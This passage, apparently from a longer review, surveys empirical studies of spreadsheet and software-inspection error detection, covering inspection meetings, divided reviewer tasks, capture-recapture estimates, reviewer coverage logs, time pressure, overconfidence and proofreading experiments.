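Reviewers might do just as well if they used the meeting time to read the document again alone. McCarthy and colleagues tested this with 21 graduate students in teams of three, who inspected two requirements documents with natural errors. Teams that read the document twice alone and then pooled their lists found 46% of the faults. Teams that searched alone and then met found 23%, and teams that only familiarised themselves with the document before meeting found 19%.

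These averages overstate the advantage because the teams didn't use each method equally often on each document. Four of the five inspections without a meeting used the document in which teams found more faults overall. Comparing the methods separately for each document is fairer.

| Method | Water-level system, 42 faults | Cruise control, 26 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Search alone twice | 47% (4 teams) | 42% (1 team) |
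| Search alone, then meet | 29% (1 team) | 23% (2 teams) |
| Read to prepare, then meet | 38% (1 team) | 15% (4 teams) |

Working alone twice still does better on both documents, but three of the six figures depend on a single team. *A Family of Empirical Studies* reports that it also did better in a later run with 27 professional developers. The slides also mention an industrial study of about 3,000 inspections, where inspections without meetings were as effective as those with them. Johnson and Tjahjono likewise found that meetings took significantly more effort without finding significantly more defects.

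There is little sign that meetings reveal particular kinds of fault that people working alone never notice, though they could still be worthwhile if they did. Of 42 faults in one document, there were five that teams with meetings found more often than teams without, and chance could easily explain all but one of those differences.

Teams can also leave out faults in a meeting that a member had already found, as happened once in Panko's experiment. Porter and Votta measured the gains and losses from meetings in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, with 48 students and 18 professionals, again in teams of three. The percentages are shares of all known faults in the documents.

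| | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| First found at the meeting | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Found by a member but missing from the team's report | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Net effect of the meeting | −3.3% | −1.7% |

Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have talked reviewers out of some real faults, and that reviewers may have forgotten others or been unable to reconstruct them. Their teams met within a day or two of reading the documents. Companies more often wait one or two weeks, so more faults might be lost.

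Porter and Votta describe their gains as consistent with Votta's 5%, but the two figures have different denominators. Votta divided by the faults that the inspection found, whereas Porter and Votta divided by all known faults. The professional teams reported only about 27% of the known faults, so 5% of the total is nearly a fifth of what they reported. Their meetings therefore turned up a fair number of new faults, although they lost slightly more than they gained.

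The clearest benefit of meeting is that it removes false alarms. Combining reviewers' lists also combines their mistaken marks, and teams that worked without meetings produced more of them. Johnson and Tjahjono found that meetings significantly reduced false alarms and that participants preferred to meet. At Lucent, only 13% of the issues that reviewers wrote down before meeting were defects that would affect how the program worked, although many of the others were reasonable complaints about style. The teams dismissed about a quarter of the issues.

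A sensible compromise is for reviewers to work separately and then go through the combined list together. *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (1978) compared seven ways of testing a small program, with 59 highly experienced professionals as participants. The methods that were most effective, considering both errors found and cost, used pairs who tested independently and then pooled their findings. For a spreadsheet, going through the list means reopening every marked cell, including those only one person marked. Keeping only the errors that a majority marked would lose much of the benefit, because the errors that extra reviewers help most to catch are often found by only one person.

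### Giving reviewers different tasks

In most of these experiments, every member of a team looked for every kind of error. If shared blind spots limit a team, it may help to have its members look for different things. Porter and Votta designed their experiment mainly to test this idea. In some teams, each of the three reviewers followed a written procedure for a different class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions. In the other teams, everyone searched for all kinds of fault, either with a checklist or without one.

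Dividing the work raised the detection rate from 35% to 51% among student teams and from 21% to 38% among professionals. The checklist did no better than an unguided search. The professional result comes from only four inspections with divided tasks, but the student result also shows a gain and comes from more teams.

The procedures covered only about half of the faults that the checklist did. *A Family of Empirical Studies* reports that reviewers who used the procedures found as many of the faults they did not cover as reviewers without a special task did, so concentrating on one class of fault did not appear to make reviewers overlook the others.

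These experiments used requirements documents, so the method might work less well on spreadsheets. On a spreadsheet team, one person could trace the formulas and another could compare the sheet with a description of the job. The second person might notice omissions such as the missing crew member.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Having two independent reviewers also makes it possible to estimate how many errors remain. Suppose that reviewer A finds 12 errors, reviewer B finds 10, and eight are on both lists. B has found eight of A's 12 errors, or two thirds. If B found two thirds of all the errors, and B's total is 10, there must be 15:

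estimated total = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together, the reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors, so one remains. The reasoning is the same as in Mills's method of planting errors in software, except that the errors A found take the place of the planted ones. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

The estimate is usually too low when some errors are harder to find than others. A's list contains more easy errors than hard ones, and B is good at finding easy errors. B's success on A's list therefore overstates how well B did on the whole spreadsheet.

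This bias can be large. Suppose a workbook has 50 errors that each of two reviewers has a 90% chance of finding, and 50 that each has a 36% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer will find 63 errors, and 47 will be on both lists. The formula gives 63 × 63 / 47, or about 84 errors in total. The reviewers have found 79 different errors, so they would conclude that about five remain, when there are 21.

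Errors that neither reviewer could find don't affect the estimate. If the workbook also lacked ten cost items that neither reviewer knew about, both lists and their overlap would stay the same, and the formula would still give 84. The two lists may agree closely because the reviewers found nearly every error, or because there are many errors that neither can find.

The estimate can also be too high. If A mostly checks the payroll sheet and B mostly checks the projections, their lists will overlap little even if both work thoroughly. False alarms also raise the estimate, because they lengthen the lists and often appear on only one of them. Porter and colleagues tried this kind of estimate at Lucent but abandoned it, partly because reviewers often found completely different defects, which makes the formula divide by zero.

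The estimate is also unstable when the numbers are small. If A and B had seven errors in common instead of eight, the estimated total would rise to about 17, with two still to find. If they had nine in common, it would fall to about 13, and the reviewers would appear to have found every error.

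## Recordings of reviewers at work and the effect of time pressure

A reviewer can miss an error by never opening the cell that contains it, or by reading the cell and seeing nothing wrong. These two failures need different remedies, but a final score doesn't distinguish between them. Bishop and McDaid therefore recorded what their 13 professionals and 34 students did while checking the payroll and expenses workbook.

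### What the recordings captured

The workbook contained a small program that recorded participants' actions, so they had nothing to install and could work without an observer in the room. The program logged the time, to a fraction of a second, whenever someone selected a cell, moved to another worksheet or changed an entry. It also logged the new contents of any changed cell. When the participant closed the file, the program saved the log on a hidden worksheet. Participants knew about the recording.

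Bishop and McDaid used the logs to calculate each participant's coverage, the share of relevant cells that the participant inspected. They excluded headings and blank cells, and counted a cell as inspected if the participant changed it or kept it selected for more than 0.3 seconds.

Selecting a cell is only a rough sign of reading it. Excel normally shows a formula only when the user selects its cell, but it shows the numbers in all cells, so people can check typed numbers without selecting them. Excel can also display every formula on a sheet at once, and the logs don't show who used that view.

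Bishop and McDaid published a sample log that contains an example of this problem. One participant moved down a column of ten payroll cells in about four seconds and back up in less than two, staying on only three of them long enough for those cells to count as inspected. Less than two minutes later, the participant changed the number in one of the other seven.

### Coverage and errors corrected

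In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, participants who covered more cells corrected more errors. Among the 44 people with usable timings, a linear fit on coverage alone accounted for 64% of the variation in the number of errors corrected (R² = 0.64). Counting a cell as covered only after a full second, instead of 0.3 seconds, made little difference (R² = 0.61).

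Bishop and McDaid's later analysis put the figure at 0.62. It fell to 0.50 when they removed the two participants with the lowest scores, so a good part of the apparent strength of the relationship came from two people. Removing the three participants who were furthest from the line raised it to 0.71. The line itself hardly moved when they left out the two weakest:

errors corrected (%) = 8.2 + 0.77 × coverage (%)

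By this formula, a reviewer who covers half the cells will correct about 47% of the errors, and one who covers 90% will correct about 77%.

Opening more cells may not itself lead a reviewer to correct more errors. Part of the link between the two is automatic, because changing a cell counts as inspecting it. Careful or skilled reviewers may also open more cells and read each one better.

### Where reviewers looked

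Both groups looked at formulas more than at typed data, and they gave totals and bottom-line figures more attention than other formulas. They gave less attention to formulas that produce text than to those that produce numbers.

Many participants opened the first cell in a row or column of equivalent formulas, but far fewer opened the rest. The drop was sharper among students than among professionals.

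Reading only the first formula in a row is a reasonable way to save time if the other cells are copies of it. But one row in the workbook tests whether each year's expenses have risen by more than 4%, by comparing the ratio of the two years' expenses with 1.04. In the last cell of that row, the limit is 104 instead of 1.04, so the answer would be "No" even if expenses rose a hundredfold. A reviewer who assumes that the rest of the row matches the first formula will miss this error. The cell also produces text, which gave people another reason to skip it.

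### A trial of a tool that highlights unvisited cells

Bishop and McDaid built a tool to draw attention to such cells. When a reviewer clicks a button, it shades every relevant cell on the sheet that the reviewer hasn't changed or selected for more than 0.3 seconds. Bishop and McDaid randomly assigned 16 software development students to check the workbook with or without the tool, eight in each group.

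The tool raised average coverage from 64% to 90%, but the students who had it corrected 62% of the errors, compared with 59% in the other group. Both groups corrected 63% of the formula errors. The students with the tool did somewhat better on the other three types, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The earlier formula predicts a correction rate of 57% for the group without the tool, close to the actual result, and 77% for the group with it. The extra coverage brought a gain of three percentage points, not the predicted 20. With only eight students in each group, the true benefit could be several points larger, or there could be none. Still, the result suggests that the earlier correlation mostly reflected differences between reviewers who cover many cells and those who cover few, rather than the effect of coverage itself.

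The students with the tool corrected 25 errors in cells it had highlighted, including 22 formula errors. These were 7.4% of all the errors the group faced. But the other group corrected just as many formula errors without help, so the students with the tool would probably have found many of the 25 anyway.

They also used the tool in different ways. One student first clicked the button on the payroll sheet after 55 minutes, when only eight cells there remained unvisited. Another clicked it four times on that sheet and went back over two of the three sheets. Selecting a cell for a third of a second was enough to remove the shading, but that is too short to work through a formula.

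### Errors that reviewers looked at and missed

Reviewers can open a cell and still miss the error in it. One formula had a limit of 7,000 instead of 70,000. The logs show that nearly all the professionals opened its cell, and they did so exactly twice, but only 38% corrected the error. Those who corrected it spent an average of 14 seconds on the first visit and 12 on the second, and those who missed it spent only slightly less time there. Nobody corrected the error on the second visit.

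Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula's logic so easily that they didn't examine the number in it. That might also explain why 58% of the students corrected the error, but with only 13 professionals, the gap between the groups could easily be due to chance. They didn't analyse the students' visit times for this cell.

Most professionals noticed a problem in the formula that referred to the wrong cell on another worksheet, but more of them repaired it wrongly than correctly. A participant who fixed the reference but left the unnecessary multiplication by four would get full credit for coverage, because any change counts as an inspection.

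Bishop and McDaid think that Excel made this repair harder than it needed to be. Excel can draw arrows from a formula to the cells it uses, but for a cell on another sheet it shows only an icon. The reviewer has to leave the formula to see what that cell contains. Displaying the cell's value, formula and headings beside the original formula might have made the unnecessary multiplication easier to spot.

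### Inspection speed and session length

Software companies have long limited how fast and for how long people inspect code. In *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko gives the usual limits as 100 to 200 lines an hour and two hours at a time. His 2016 paper recommends about 100 lines an hour and sessions of about one hour.

Panko draws on records of real inspections, including data from Basili and Perricone and from Russell. The table shows their results, with errors found per hour calculated from the other two columns.

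| Data | Lines inspected per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Basili and Perricone | 150 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Basili and Perricone | 200 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Russell | 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Russell | 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Russell | 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

In Russell's data, inspectors who worked five times as fast found 78% fewer errors per line, but about the same number per hour. At those rates, a team inspecting 750 lines would find six errors in one hour or 28 in five hours.

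These figures are counts of errors found, not detection rates. The errors may also partly determine the speed, since inspectors who find many faults have to stop and record them, while simple code is quick to read and probably has fewer faults. Weller's data, which Panko also reports, show the same pattern and have the same weakness. Teams of three found errors in 2.4% of lines when they prepared at under 200 lines an hour, and in 1.2% when they prepared faster.

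AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco, which ended in 2006. It recommends a looser limit of 200 to 400 lines at a time, reviewed at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour. Developers found fewer defects per line when they reviewed more than 200 lines at once. The company that analysed the data sold the review software, and the summary omits the statistical methods.

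The Cisco article also recommends stopping after an hour, but it reaches this figure largely by combining the other two limits, since reviewing 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes one hour. O'Reilly's *A Developer Does a Little Code Review* describes more direct evidence from Dunsmore's research in 2000. People reviewing code alone found about one defect every ten minutes for roughly the first hour, and then the rate suddenly dropped.

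The reviewers may have been tired, or they may by then have found most of the defects they were capable of finding. Giving them fresh code after an hour would help to separate the two explanations, because their performance would recover unless they were tired.

Panko acknowledges that nobody has established equivalent limits for spreadsheets. If a formula took as long to inspect as a line of code, a workbook with 400 different formulas would take about four hours at 100 an hour, spread over several sessions. This estimate is only a starting point because formulas vary so much in length and difficulty.

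### Estimates of how stress affects errors

Panko also reproduces a table from a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann, who estimated how stress changes people's error rates. The figures are expert estimates, not results from an experiment with spreadsheets. The table has separate figures for tasks that follow a set procedure and tasks that require people to diagnose problems and make decisions as they go.

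| Stress | Type of task | Experienced worker | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Either | ×2 | ×2 |
| Optimum | Set procedure | ×1 | ×1 |
| Optimum | Diagnosis and decisions | ×1 | ×2 |
| Moderately high | Set procedure | ×2 | ×4 |
| Moderately high | Diagnosis and decisions | ×5 | ×10 |

Suppose an experienced builder normally makes errors in 2% of cells and is building a sheet that requires diagnosis and decisions. Moderately high stress would raise the error rate to 10%, and the chance of at least one error in a chain of 25 cells would rise from 40% to 93%.

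We can't use the multipliers to estimate how many errors a stressed reviewer would miss, because a reviewer who normally misses 40% of errors would miss 200% with a multiplier of five.

### Experiments that changed the time available

Testing whether extra time helps reviewers requires assigning that time at random, and no experiment on checking spreadsheets appears to have done so. Comparing people who chose to work quickly or slowly isn't a good substitute, because careful people may take longer and find more, while skilled people may find more in less time. Bishop and McDaid's professionals, for example, were faster than the students and corrected more errors, but this doesn't show that the students would have done better by working faster.

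The closest spreadsheet study on time pressure is about building spreadsheets rather than reviewing them. In *Towards a Spreadsheet Engineering*, Vemula, Ball and Thorne (2008) gave 19 employees of an Indian outsourcing company a different task on each of five days, with less time each day. The share who produced a correct spreadsheet was 89% with 24 minutes, 74% with 20, 53% with 16, 47% with 12 and 26% with eight.

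Time pressure may explain only part of this large difference, because the tasks may not have been equally hard. The eight-minute task was to calculate average pay by department, and Vemula and colleagues had used it in two other experiments at the same company. In those experiments, 24 people worked alone for 30 minutes and also had to draw a chart. Only ten of them (42%) calculated the averages correctly. On that comparison, the shorter time lowered the success rate by 16 percentage points rather than 63, and with so few people even that difference could be due to chance.

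Spreadsheet builders cited time pressure more often than any other cause of their errors in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), an audit of spreadsheets in use. But time pressure is easier to admit than a lack of knowledge, which the auditors could sometimes see.

The most informative experiment on reviewing under time pressure is *Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014), in which 54 students looked for defects in software requirements documents while also writing test cases. The design had students review one document under time pressure and another without it. To create the pressure, the researchers multiplied each student's score by a number that fell steadily from 1.8 after five minutes to 0.2 after 85.

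| | With time pressure | Without time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4.32 | 4.77 |
| Defects found per hour | 5.90 | 4.32 |

These averages imply that the students under time pressure spent roughly a third less time and clearly found more defects per hour. They found 9% fewer defects in total, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a moderate decrease in defects found to a small increase.

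Students who spent longer found more defects, with a correlation of 0.43, but those who felt more rushed didn't find fewer. Mäntylä and colleagues conclude that pressure reduces detection only by reducing the time people spend. The correlation is weak support for this, since the students who spent longer may have been more diligent.

Experience may also matter. Students who had reviewed requirements before found 5.0 defects under pressure and 4.5 without it, while the others found 4.0 under pressure and 4.9 without it. A difference between the groups this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time.

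*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review of the field, reports a clearer loss in an earlier experiment on manual software testing. Testers under time pressure found significantly fewer defects in total but more per hour. Mäntylä and colleagues put the gain per hour at 71%, though they caution that the two groups didn't work in equal conditions. The review also describes an experiment on choosing software, in which people under time pressure looked at items more briefly and focused on higher-level matters instead of details. A spreadsheet reviewer who did the same might easily overlook a missing zero.

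Other studies have only measured how long people chose to take. Angosta, Ebmeyer and colleagues (2016), in *Full speed ahead*, had 154 students check data in Excel against 20 paper sheets. The correlation between time and accuracy was 0.14 and not statistically significant. Many students corrected every error, which left little room for extra time to help. Angosta and colleagues also assigned the students to four checking methods, one of which required retyping all the data, so some of the differences in time came from the method. *Review Time as Predictor for the Quality of Model Inspections*, an experiment on checking software design models, likewise contradicted the assumption that longer reviews find more defects.

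### What auditors neglect when time is short

Experiments with auditors, who work to budgets and filing deadlines, give a better idea of which checks suffer under time pressure. Mäntylä and colleagues summarise a study by McDaniel of 179 professional auditors, in which time pressure made the auditors more efficient but less effective, much as in the software testing experiment.

Mocadlo (2016), in *How Do Auditors Order Their Tasks*, reports that McDaniel's auditors who had a structured list of steps skipped some entirely and completed the others, while those with looser instructions tended to do part of every step without finishing any. A supervisor can see that a step was skipped, but partial work on every step may look like a complete review.

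Time pressure seems to reduce performance more on harder tasks. Bowrin and King tested 63 public accountants in *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness* (2010). Mocadlo reports that a shorter time limit made no difference on the simpler task in that study but lowered performance on the more complex one. In an experiment by Braun (2000), auditors under time pressure concentrated on how often misstatements occurred and paid less attention to features that might indicate fraud.

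In Mocadlo's own experiment, experienced auditors had two tasks to complete within a single time limit, set either above or below the time the tasks were expected to take. One task was to verify that sales had been recorded correctly, which has a definite answer. The other was to assess an accounting estimate, which requires judgement.

Auditors tended to verify the sales first. Among those who did, the tighter time limit reduced performance on the estimate but not on the sales. Among those who began with the estimate, the tighter limit reduced performance on both tasks about equally. Because the auditors chose the order themselves, the two groups may have differed in other ways, so the experiment can't show that starting with the estimate, the harder task, would protect performance on it.

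Warning auditors that the estimate was high-risk didn't improve their work on it. But *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* (Pietsch and Messier, 2017) describes an experiment by Coram and colleagues in which auditors under time pressure skipped items in a sample only when the risk of misstatement was low.

Pietsch and Messier try to explain such mixed results with a theory from psychology that moderate pressure improves performance by focusing attention, while severe pressure harms it by causing anxiety. Swain and Guttmann's estimates follow a similar pattern, with more errors under very low or high stress than at levels in between. But unless researchers establish beforehand how much pressure counts as moderate for a given task, the theory fits a gain, a loss or no change.

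If spreadsheet reviewers respond to deadlines as Mocadlo's auditors did, they will keep comparing typed numbers with their sources but spend less time checking whether the model makes sense. They would miss more logic errors and omissions, which are already among the hardest to find.

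## How sure reviewers are and how sure they should be

After reading through a spreadsheet, a reviewer decides whether to stop based on how many errors they think are left. Panko reports that the 60 students who found 63% of eight planted errors while working alone believed they were more accurate than they were.

How sure the students should have been depends on whether they were judging the share of errors they had found or whether any errors remained. A student who judged their own work accurately would, on average, estimate that they had found 63% of the errors. The same student should be almost certain that the sheet still contains an error, because the chance of finding all eight is about one in 40. A student can therefore estimate the share well and still be far too sure that the sheet has no errors left.

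### Engineers who estimated their own detection rate

In at least one experiment, software inspectors estimated fairly well what share of the defects they had found. In *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999), 30 professional developers at Bosch Telecom searched program code for planted defects. Each worked alone with a checklist on one of three pieces of code, which had 8 to 11 known defects each, and then estimated what percentage they had found.

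The researchers used each developer's estimate of the percentage of defects they had found to calculate an implied total. A developer who finds six defects and believes that is 75% of them implies a total of eight. If there are really ten, the developer has found only 60% and is overconfident, and the implied total is 20% too low.

The median error was zero, so the developers as a group tended neither to overestimate nor to underestimate, but individual estimates were less reliable. A quarter of the implied totals were at least 25% too low, which means that those developers overstated the share of defects they had found by a third or more. One who had found 57%, for example, would have claimed at least 76%. Another quarter of the totals were at least 21% too high. More experienced developers were not detectably better at estimating.

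Reviewers can also have a median error of zero without knowing how well they did. If most people find about half of the defects, those who guess "about half" will be right on average.

A 1985 study by Selby, which El Emam and colleagues cite, is better evidence that inspectors know something about their own performance. Among people who read code to find faults, the correlation between the share of faults they estimated they had found and the share they had actually found was 0.79. People who found more therefore tended to give higher estimates, but those estimates weren't necessarily accurate, since the correlation would be just as high if everyone had overestimated by 20 percentage points.

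### Builders who estimated their own accuracy

Most figures on confidence come from people who built spreadsheets rather than reviewed them. In a 1987 experiment by Brown and Gould, nine experienced developers built 27 spreadsheets, 63% of which contained errors. On average, the developers described themselves as "quite confident", but this was only four on a five-point scale, so it is hard to say how overconfident they were.

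In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko (2003) had his students build a two-year income statement for a company selling microwave slow cookers. Thirty-five worked alone and 45 worked in groups of three. Each student then estimated the probability that the finished spreadsheet contained an error.

| | Working alone | In groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate for own spreadsheet | 18% | 13% |
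| Median estimate for own spreadsheet | 10% | 5% |
| Average estimate for others working the same way | 22% | 21% |
| Spreadsheets that contained an error | 86% | 27% |

If the students had judged their chances correctly, their average estimate would have been close to the share of spreadsheets with errors. For those working alone, it was 68 percentage points too low, and none of the 35 gave an estimate as high as 86%. The groups came much closer, mainly because they built better spreadsheets. They were not more cautious, and were in fact slightly more confident than the people working alone. There were only 15 groups, so their 27% is four spreadsheets.

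Seeing the results did little to change people's minds. When Panko showed a class the results afterwards and asked which students thought they were among the 14% who had succeeded, well over half raised their hands.

### What a warning changed

Panko then tested whether telling people the failure rate before they started would help. Fifty-five students each built two spreadsheets, one for the wall and one for a harder version of the slow-cooker income statement. He told 28 of them that 40% of earlier students had got the wall wrong and 80% had got the income statement wrong. The other 27 received no warning.

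| | Estimated chance of an error, after building | Spreadsheets that contained an error |
|---|---|---|
| Income statement, no warning | 30% | 85% |
| Income statement, warning | 52% | 68% |
| Wall, no warning | 31% | 52% |
| Wall, warning | 34% | 46% |

Two of the students who weren't warned (7%) got both spreadsheets right, compared with seven of those who were (25%). Panko reports a z-value of 1.78, meaning the gap was 1.78 times its standard error. In the text he gives the significance level as 0.40, apparently a misprint for the 0.040 in his table.

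Even the p-value of 0.040 overstates the evidence, because it counts only the probability of an improvement this large arising by chance, and not of an equally large decline. An exact test, which suits groups this small, gives about 0.08 when it also counts only improvements. Neither spreadsheet showed a significant improvement by itself.

The paper also gives two figures for the share of warned students who failed to get both right, 75% in one place and 73% in another. Of the two, only 75% is possible with 28 people. Panko's *Are We Overconfident in Our Understanding of Overconfidence?* later described the reduction in errors as minimal.

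The warning had a clearer effect on confidence, but the effect faded. Before they started building, the warned students put their chance of an error at 56% on average, and the others put theirs at 37%. Both groups became more confident while they worked. Afterwards, the figures were 43% and 31%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

On the income statement, the warned students' estimates were much closer to the truth. But Panko had more or less given them the answer, so this doesn't show they had become better at judging their own work.

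### Trust in long, well-formatted spreadsheets

People may be overconfident partly because they don't realise how quickly small risks add up. In the warning experiment, Panko also asked students to estimate the chance of an error in a single cell, and the average answer was 12.5%. At that rate, the 25-cell wall would be wrong 96.5% of the time and the 42-cell income statement 99.6% of the time. The students were too pessimistic about single cells, where the usual error rate is a few per cent, and too optimistic about whole spreadsheets. If they had simply believed they were better than other people, they would have been too optimistic about both.

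A 1996 experiment by Reithel and colleagues suggests that people make a similar mistake about other people's spreadsheets. Participants looked at a short and a long spreadsheet with poor formatting, and a short and a long one with good formatting. They had only modest confidence in three of them, but much more in the long, well-formatted one.

The short, well-formatted spreadsheet had fewer places for an error than the long one, and its formatting could just as well be a sign of a careful builder. A spreadsheet four times as long would be as safe only if its builder's error rate per cell were about a quarter as high.

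Panko offers two explanations. People may have answered an easier question, such as whether the spreadsheet looked professional. Or they may have seen that it was too long to check easily and taken the formatting as a reason not to try. Either habit could lead reviewers to give the least scrutiny to the spreadsheets that need it most. Reithel's participants gave only their impressions, however, and might have changed their minds after inspecting the spreadsheet cell by cell.

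### Why checking makes people surer

Reviewers know only about the errors they find, and Panko argues that this is why people come away from a check impressed with their own ability. As Panko describes it, someone who looks over a spreadsheet's results to see if they are reasonable grows more confident whether or not they find errors, because finding a few makes them feel effective and finding none makes the spreadsheet seem correct.

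Finding errors should often make a reviewer less confident in the spreadsheet. Suppose that half of all builders make errors in 1% of cells and the other half in 5%, and that a reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each error in a 100-cell sheet. If the reviewer finds no errors, about 0.5 remain on average. If the reviewer finds three, about 1.9 remain on average, because the sheet probably came from a builder with the 5% error rate.

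Panko compares the false reassurance to that of ships' officers in a simulator study. The officers repeatedly came dangerously close to other vessels and became more confident in their skill each time they avoided a collision.

Spending longer on a task can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp gave people a case study in four parts and asked them the same kind of questions after each. After the first part, they answered 26% of the questions correctly but thought they had answered 33% correctly. Their confidence grew with each further part, but their accuracy did not increase significantly, and by the end more than 90% of them were overconfident. Reviewers do find some new errors when they read a spreadsheet a second time, but their confidence may rise more than those errors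 justify.

People also show what psychologists call the hard-easy effect: as a task gets harder, their accuracy falls a lot but their confidence falls only slightly. For example, the students who received no warning gave almost the same estimate for both spreadsheets, 30% and 31%, although 85% of the income statements were wrong and only 52% of the walls. If reviewers behave the same way, they will be most overconfident about spreadsheets whose errors are hard to find.

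Overconfidence may lead people to stop checking too soon. A reviewer who believes one reading finds 90% of the errors will see little need for another. If each reading actually finds 60% of the errors still present, it takes three readings to get past 90%. In an unpublished study that Panko mentions, developers said they didn't see how their spreadsheets could contain errors after they had spent so much time testing them. When asked whether testing took up 20% to 40% of their time, they typically said that would be crazy.

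The evidence that confidence itself causes people to stop checking early is weaker. In the warning experiment, people with lower confidence made fewer errors, which is consistent with this, but Panko didn't measure how much they checked.

Confidence can also reflect skill. In *Self-efficacy, confidence, and overconfidence as contributing factors to spreadsheet development errors*, Takaki (2005) found that among people who were highly confident in their spreadsheets, those with high self-efficacy (a belief in their general ability to do such tasks) made fewer errors than those with low self-efficacy.

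### Whether reviewers are as overconfident as builders

Nobody tells builders or reviewers about the errors they missed. But the figures for builders probably don't apply directly to reviewers. Panko asked builders whether their own work contained any error at all, and people may be reluctant to think it does. A reviewer is judging somebody else's work and usually starts by assuming it may be wrong.

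Panko's builders and the Bosch developers were asked different questions, which could explain much of the difference between them. It is easier to admit to finding only 60% of the defects than to admit that a finished spreadsheet is probably wrong. The Bosch developers had also just attended an introduction to software inspection, which may have made them more cautious. Researchers could compare the two questions directly by asking the same reviewers to estimate both the share of errors they had found and the chance that any remained.

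Until someone does this, it is safest to assume that reviewers tend to be overconfident on spreadsheets, but by an unknown amount. Even in the Bosch results, half of the implied totals were wrong by more than about a fifth, so there is little reason to rely on one reviewer's estimate.

### Feedback on one's own results

Experience alone doesn't correct overconfidence. Panko cites a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that experts judge their own accuracy well only in occupations where they get consistent, detailed feedback. Expert bridge players see the result of every hand and analyse it, and their confidence matches their performance. Blackjack dealers see just as many hands but have no reason to analyse them, and they judge their chances at blackjack no better than anyone else.

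Laboratory studies also suggest that feedback can reduce overconfidence, though not every kind of feedback works. In one experiment that Panko describes, people became less overconfident over a long series of questions when they were told after each answer whether it was right. In another, feedback on only five deceptively difficult problems had the same effect.

Sieck and Arkes had less success. Their participants predicted whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide, and could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time. They rarely used it, did worse than it, and were highly overconfident. Neither telling them the right answers nor giving them ordinary feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy helped. Only an enhanced version of that feedback reduced their overconfidence, and it also led them to use the equation more and predict more accurately.

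People can dismiss general facts about others more easily than records of their own work. Panko's class dismissed such facts when they raised their hands. Panko recommends the Personal Software Process, in which programmers keep detailed data on their own work, including their errors. He reports that the results typically shock them.

A reviewer would need results from many spreadsheets to estimate their detection rate well, because one spreadsheet provides very little evidence. Someone who finds five of eight errors could plausibly have a true detection rate of 24–91%. If they find 63 of 100 errors of similar difficulty, the plausible range narrows to 53–72%.

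Becoming less overconfident may not make people more accurate. In a 2002 experiment by Justin Goo, which Panko summarises, feedback made spreadsheet builders somewhat less overconfident but did not significantly reduce their errors. However, a reviewer who knows that they miss a third of the errors can ask for a second reviewer.

In ordinary work, reviewers rarely learn how many errors they miss. A missed error may never be found, and even if someone finds it later, the person who approved the spreadsheet may never hear of it. Planting errors in some spreadsheets would let reviewers find out.

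## Experiments with planted errors in papers, text and copied data

When researchers plant errors in ordinary text and scientific papers, detection rates vary far more than they do for spreadsheets. Proofreaders find about nine in ten of the easiest misspellings, while reviewers for a medical journal found about three in ten of the major errors in a research paper. Much of the difference seems to depend on what the reader can compare an error with.

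### Misspellings and wrong words

In Panko's summary of proofreading experiments, people find about 85% to 95% of misspellings that don't form a word, such as "ther" for "there". They find only about 70% of those that form another word, such as "love" for "live", and far fewer grammatical errors. Participants missed these errors even though they looked at every word, much like the professionals who opened the cell with the wrong limit but didn't correct it.

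A reader can tell that "ther" is wrong without reading the rest of the sentence, but has to work out what the sentence should mean to notice that "love" is wrong. Noticing a grammatical error may also require comparing words that are some distance apart. In "The list of missing invoices are on page two", every word is spelled correctly and "invoices are" looks fine, but the verb should agree with "list".

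If a report contains ten misspellings that aren't words and ten that form other words, a proofreader who finds 90% of the first kind and 70% of the second will miss one of the first and three of the second. With a simple spelling checker, an even larger share of the remaining errors will be real words, because the checker flags nearly everything that isn't in its dictionary and nothing that is.

A mistyped number is still a valid number, so it is more like a misspelling that forms a real word ("love") than one that doesn't ("ther"). Detection rates for misspellings that form no word are therefore a poor guide to how many wrong figures a reviewer will notice.

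Panko reports that proofreaders' detection rates fall steeply as words get longer, and in his 1999 spreadsheet experiment he also found lower rates for longer formulas.

### Why readers overlook letters

Skilled readers recognise most words at a glance and focus on the sentence's meaning, so they can miss individual letters. Psychologists study this by asking people to read a passage and mark every instance of one letter. People miss the letter more often in function words, such as "the", than in less common content words, which carry more of the meaning.

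One explanation is that people have seen "the" so often that they may recognise it as a single unit without processing its letters. Koriat and Greenberg (1991), in *Syntactic Control of Letter Detection*, tested this with made-up Hebrew and English words, which nobody could have seen before. People still missed more letters when a made-up word took the place of a function word, such as "the", than when it took the place of a content word.

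A word's role in the sentence must therefore matter as well as its familiarity. Readers may use function words to work out how the sentence fits together, then quickly move their attention to the words that carry the meaning. That would also help explain why people overlook a repeated "the".

In the experiments in *Proofreading familiar text*, people found spelling errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew. Following the meaning probably takes less effort the second time, which leaves more attention for spelling.

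This is compatible with the trouble people have proofreading their own work, because someone who has only read a passage before has no memory of what they meant to write that could interfere.

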